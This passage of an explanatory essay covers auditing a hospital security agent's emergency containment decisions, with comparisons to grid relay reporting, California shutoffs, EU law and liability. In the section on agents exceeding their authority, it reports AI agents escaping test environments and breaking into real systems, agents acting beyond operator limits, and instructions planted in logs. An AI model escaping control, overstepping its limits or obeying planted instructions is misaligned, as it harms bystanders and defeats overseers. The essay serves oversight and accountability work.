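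## Auditing emergency decisions afterwards

An engineer whom the agent didn't ask beforehand can still check its decision the next morning, if the agent recorded enough at the time.

### The audit record

For the night when the hold failed and the agent isolated the records server, the record might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence at the time | File alarm at 3:00, network alarm at 3:03, probability of ransomware 0.91 |
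| Options considered | Wait, keep the hold, isolate the server, disconnect the network |
| Predicted harm | 10 ward-hours from isolating the server, about 32 from waiting |
| Rule applied | Version 7 of the policy, with each condition and its result |
| Action | Isolated the server at 3:03 for 30 minutes, renewed twice |
| Release | Engineer gave the wards a clean copy of the records at 4:15 |
| Actual harm | 14.4 ward-hours and one late dose |

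The agent should write the first five entries as it acts, because an explanation that a language model writes later may not describe what led to the decision. It should also save the original alerts, and keep everything where neither the agent nor an intruder can change it. Without the list of options, an auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had looked for a hold. Even though the decision was right, comparing the 10 predicted ward-hours with the 14.4 actual ones lets the hospital correct its estimate before the next attack.

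Poor records can lead to more collateral harm. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that when nobody can observe an AI system's reasons for a decision, an organisation may not know how far an incident extends and may suspend far more than necessary.

### Judging a decision without hindsight

Suppose the agent isolates the server whenever no hold is available and the probability of ransomware is 0.3. Seven of every ten isolations will turn out to be false alarms, yet under the hospital's figures all ten decisions were right. An auditor who counted the seven as bad decisions would push the hospital to raise the threshold, and patients would lose more ward-hours to ransomware than they gained from fewer false alarms. It would also be a mistake to praise an agent that waited when the probability was 0.9 just because there turned out to be no ransomware.

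Knowing the outcome affects experts' judgement too. In 1991, Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in cases where a patient was injured. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, although the care described was the same. A hospital can reduce this bias by having the auditor assess the first five entries before seeing the last two.

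An agent cannot excuse a false containment by saying it did not know a backup was due at 3:00, when a two-second query would have revealed it.

The auditor can also check the agent's probabilities over many decisions. Suppose the agent isolated 50 machines, and its estimates of the probability that each was under attack averaged 0.9. About 45 should have been under attack. If the engineers find only 30 real attacks, the agent is overconfident, even if each decision followed from its estimate.

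### The harm that never happened

An auditor can observe only the outcome of what the agent did. When the agent isolates the server, nobody finds out what the ransomware would have done to the pharmacy. If the agent had waited, the hospital would have seen the damage from the attack but not the effects of isolating the server early.

The auditor often doesn't need an exact figure for the damage ransomware would have done. If the probability of ransomware was 0.91, isolation was the better choice as long as the ransomware would have done more than about 1 ward-hour of extra damage in the twenty minutes before the engineer looked, and almost any real ransomware would have. At a probability of 0.3, it would have had to do more than 23 ward-hours, so the verdict depends on a number nobody can observe.

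There are several imperfect ways to estimate how much damage an attack would have done without the agent. One is to run the agent in audit mode, which Microsoft uses for new detectors, so that it only records what it would have done. This shows when the agent would have chosen the wrong target and how much damage real attacks do before a person responds. But a hospital shouldn't leave an agent in audit mode for long if patients are suffering from attacks it could have stopped.

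Replaying old incidents is cheaper, and the hospital can repeat it for every new version of the agent. But a recorded attacker can't react to what the new version does. If the new version isolates the server at 3:03, the attacker's logged actions at 3:10 are weak evidence of what the attacker would have done.

A digital twin can simulate the attack with and without the isolation, provided somebody specifies how the attacker would have behaved. Running the simulation with a slow, a typical and a fast attacker is safer than trusting a single run. If isolation gives the better outcome every time, the auditor can be fairly confident in the decision to isolate.

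The hospital could instead compare attacks that the agent contained with similar ones that it didn't. This comparison can mislead because agents contain the attacks that look worst. Suppose mild attacks do 5 ward-hours of damage without containment, and severe ones do 50 without it and 20 with it. If the agent contains only the severe ones, containment will seem to quadruple the damage, even though it reduces the damage from severe attacks by 60%.

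One solution is for the agent to choose at random between acting and waiting when the probability is very close to the action threshold and no hold is available. Both choices then have almost the same expected harm, so the experiment adds little risk for patients, though an ethics committee should still approve it. One hospital would see too few such cases to learn anything, but a few hundred hospitals using the same agent might see enough.

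### What to measure

No single measure covers both the harm an agent does and the harm it allows.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| False containment rate | False containments divided by all containments | How much harm each one did |
| Time to release | Time from the containment until people can use the service again | Who couldn't wait that long |
| Bystander-hours lost | People cut off, multiplied by hours, for right and wrong containments | How badly each person needed the service |
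| Harm from failures to act | Damage after the evidence passed the threshold and before anyone acted | Attacks that nobody noticed |

Suppose four of an agent's 40 containments in a year are false. Three each cut off one receptionist for 20 minutes, and the fourth cuts off 60 people for three hours. The fourth accounts for 180 of the 181 bystander-hours caused by false containments. The false containment rate of 10% and the median time to release of 20 minutes for the four sound tolerable because neither reflects the size of that mistake. The hospital should therefore report its worst cases as well as its averages, and count patients in intensive care separately.

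The false containment rate also needs a fixed definition, because dividing false containments by all containments gives a very different number from dividing them by all harmless events. OpenSec uses a third definition, the share of incidents with at least one mistake.

When an agent fails to act, auditors should measure the delay from when the evidence justified acting. Measuring it from when the intruder first got in would judge the agent with hindsight.

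### Three hundred clean trials

Before letting an agent act alone, a hospital might test it 300 times and find no wrong action. If the true error rate is *e* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *e*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 0.0099. At 95% confidence, the hospital can therefore rule out only error rates above roughly 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit.

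If a hospital's agent acts 20 times a year, a 1% error rate means one wrong action every five years, which may be acceptable. If 250 hospitals use the same agent, it acts 5,000 times a year and could make 50 mistakes. Ruling out more than one mistake a year across all of them would take about 15,000 trials without an error.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real nights. If the 300 trials are 20 scenarios run 15 times each, and the agent nearly always does the same thing in the same scenario, the hospital learns little more than it would from 20 trials. Twenty error-free trials can't rule out an error rate of 14%. A major update to the model also weakens the old evidence, because the hospital tested a different agent.

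Simulation can supply many of the trials, and use in real hospitals can supply more if someone collects the results. No single hospital will ever have 15,000 containments to study, so hospitals would need to pool their records.

### How North America counts relay errors

Power companies already pool records of this kind. A relay "misoperation" is a protection system's failure to work as intended. This includes tripping when it shouldn't, tripping too slowly, and failing to trip when it should. Under a reliability standard, owners normally have 120 days after a breaker opens to determine whether a misoperation was involved. Once they find the cause, they then have 60 days to plan a correction or explain why they won't make one. They report their misoperations and total operations to a central database, as NERC's *M-9 Correct Protection System Operations* describes.

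NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counted 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 operations in 2024, or 5.6%. This was the lowest count in five years. The rate was about 12% in the north-east and 4.3% in Texas. Flooding and repeated faults in the same equipment contributed to the high north-eastern rate, but so did a change in how one company decided what to report.

Unnecessary trips are by far the most common misoperations of grid protection systems, according to *NERC MISOPS*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study. In the western region, WECC's *Indicator Dashbard Report Q4 2025* counted 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations (4.3%) in the last quarter of 2025. Six of the 53, or about 11%, were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault. These were more serious because the fault stays on the grid for longer and equipment further away has to clear it. An audit that counted only unnecessary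 trips would have missed them.

The misoperation rate can also fall without any relay working better. The previous quarter's 3.4% was the lowest ever in the West, but WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q3 2025* attributes it to an unusually high number of operations and notes that other quarters had fewer misoperations. Similarly, a hospital's false containment rate would fall during a wave of real attacks, even if its staff lost just as many hours to false containments.

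A rate of 5.6% may also make the errors seem less important than they are. Misoperations were involved in 34 of the 60 transmission-related events that NERC analysed in 2024, though they may not have caused all of them. NERC gives each misoperation an impact score based on voltage, type of equipment, cause and category. An unknown cause raises the score because the error is more likely to happen again. This is worth copying for AI agents, because their mistakes are often hard to explain. But the score measures the effect on the grid, so it can't replace a count of the bystanders harmed.

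Owners report their own errors, so someone else has to check the reports. In one region, specialists from different companies review them every quarter for common causes, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025). Incorrect settings are among the most common causes across the continent, which means many of these split-second failures began with mistakes that people had plenty of time to catch.

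Nobody seems to keep a comparable register of false containments. It would be harder to maintain, because engineers can usually tell from recordings whether a line had a fault, while a wrongly isolated laptop may go back into service without anyone investigating.

### California's reports after each shutoff

California's shutoffs are rarer than relay operations and affect many more people at a time, so the state requires a full account of each. A utility must report to the Public Utilities Commission within ten business days of the end of a shutoff. It must describe the weather and other conditions it considered, list the alternatives, and explain why the shutoff was a last resort. It must also state where and for how long the power was off, and how many customers of each type lost it, including those on the medical list. The report also covers the customers the utility failed to warn, the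 complaints it received, and the wind damage its crews found on the lines.

This covers nearly everything in the hospital's audit record. Local governments and residents' groups can read the reports and dispute them, which gives bystanders a say they lack in NERC's statistics. But the utility writes the account of its own decision afterwards. The commission can penalise a utility for a bad shutoff, but probably not before the next windy season.

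A hospital could record routine laptop isolations in a register that it reviews quarterly, and require a written report each time the records server is isolated, because that affects enough people to justify one. Ward staff should be able to add their own account of the harm, since the security team may never hear about a late dose of medication.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as "high-risk" if they are safety components used to manage road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, among other uses. An AI controller that chose which customers to disconnect from a grid would probably qualify. Its provider would have to design it to log events automatically, and the provider and the operator would each have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Trained people would have to be able to interpret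 its output, override it and stop it safely. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027.

The hospital's agent would probably fall outside this category, because hospitals are not on the list and the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The gap is odd, since isolating a server can endanger patients just as a power cut can.

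In most high-risk areas, the EU AI Act lets people demand an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, and requires public bodies to assess a system's effects on people's rights before using it. The Act exempts critical infrastructure from both requirements. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short, because a patient could take longer than that to discover that a missed treatment did lasting damage.

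### When the agent exceeds its authority

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several developers escaped from test environments and broke into the systems of real organisations. In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies add that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy them.

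The guidance covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Developers should set criteria for rating an incident's severity, build ways to stop an agent quickly, and open a channel for outsiders to report harm. After an incident, they should keep the evidence, coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance also calls for company executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

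The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. If the hospital's agent followed its policy and isolated the server in response to a false alarm, this would not be a control incident, even if patients were harmed. Disconnecting the whole network in breach of the policy would be one. But if the agent did so because an attacker had planted an instruction in a log, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, and not primarily as a control incident. A hospital that adopted this definition unchanged would therefore leave out much of the collateral harm its agent could cause.

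The definition of a near-miss is more useful. It covers events that caused no control incident but created a foreseeable risk of one, such as a runtime shield blocking an agent's command to isolate five servers. Near-misses will usually be more common than accidents, so an auditor can learn from them sooner.

Independent review is another of the practices, and the agencies warn against relying only on other AI systems to monitor an agent. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress that October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring, because there is too much data for people to read. A hospital could have software search all the records and have a person read a random sample, along with every case in which a patient came to harm.

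NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists evidence collection and the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as future work. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Victims are at least in a weak position, because they can't insist that a developer follow voluntary advice.

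### Who pays for the harm

A patient harmed by a false containment would usually have to prove carelessness, for example that the hospital gave the agent too much authority or that the agent's maker ignored errors in testing. The audit record could settle the case, which gives a careless hospital a reason to keep poor records. Courts or regulators could remove that incentive by presuming fault when required records are missing.

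Injured bystanders may get no compensation even when someone was at fault. During New York's 1977 blackout, Julius Strauss, aged 77, fell on the dark basement stairs of his apartment building. Courts had found the power company, Consolidated Edison, grossly negligent. But in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court held that the company owed him nothing for the fall, because the landlord, not Strauss, was the customer for the building's common areas. The court feared that liability to everyone affected by a citywide blackout would have no limit.

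Lawsuits over the CrowdStrike failure also had contrasting results. In May 2025, a judge in Georgia let Delta Air Lines, a CrowdStrike customer, pursue most of its claims. The following month, a federal judge in Texas dismissed a suit by airline passengers, ruling that federal airline law overrode their claims. People harmed by the 2021 Texas power cuts faced another obstacle when the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that ERCOT, which had ordered the cuts, had sovereign immunity.

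The EU's new Product Liability Directive will help some injured bystanders seek compensation. It covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was negligent. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when a product's technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

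Liability for defects or negligence may not help a patient harmed by a justified action. For example, the agent may have worked properly and isolated a server that really was infected. The attacker is to blame but will rarely pay. *Vincent v. Lake Erie* supports requiring a party that protects its own property by harming someone else to pay for the harm, and here that party is the hospital. It seems fairer for the hospital to pay, and spread the cost through insurance, than for one patient to bear the loss from an action that protected everyone else.

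PG&E's payments after the October 2019 power shutoff are a partial precedent for compensation. The company credited affected households $100 each and small businesses $250, about $86 million in total. But it was responding to anger at how badly it had handled the shutoff, and the commission later counted the credits towards PG&E's $106 million penalty.

A better model is the US vaccine injury programme, which compensates people harmed by certain vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. Its money comes from a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so everyone who benefits from vaccination contributes. Hospitals that use response agents could set up a similar fund. If 200 hospitals each paid $5,000 a year, the fund would collect $1 million a year, enough for many small claims but perhaps only one serious injury.

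The main objection to compensation without fault is that it could make hospitals too slow to act. Suppose a hospital had to pay for all the harm from isolating its server but only half of the extra harm from waiting. If it considered only its own losses, its threshold for acting would rise from 0.286 to 10/(10 + 12.5), or 0.44, and it would leave the ransomware running when it should have acted. A shared fund avoids this if it compensates patients for both kinds of harm and bases each hospital's contribution on the quality of its decisions, including unjustified delays.
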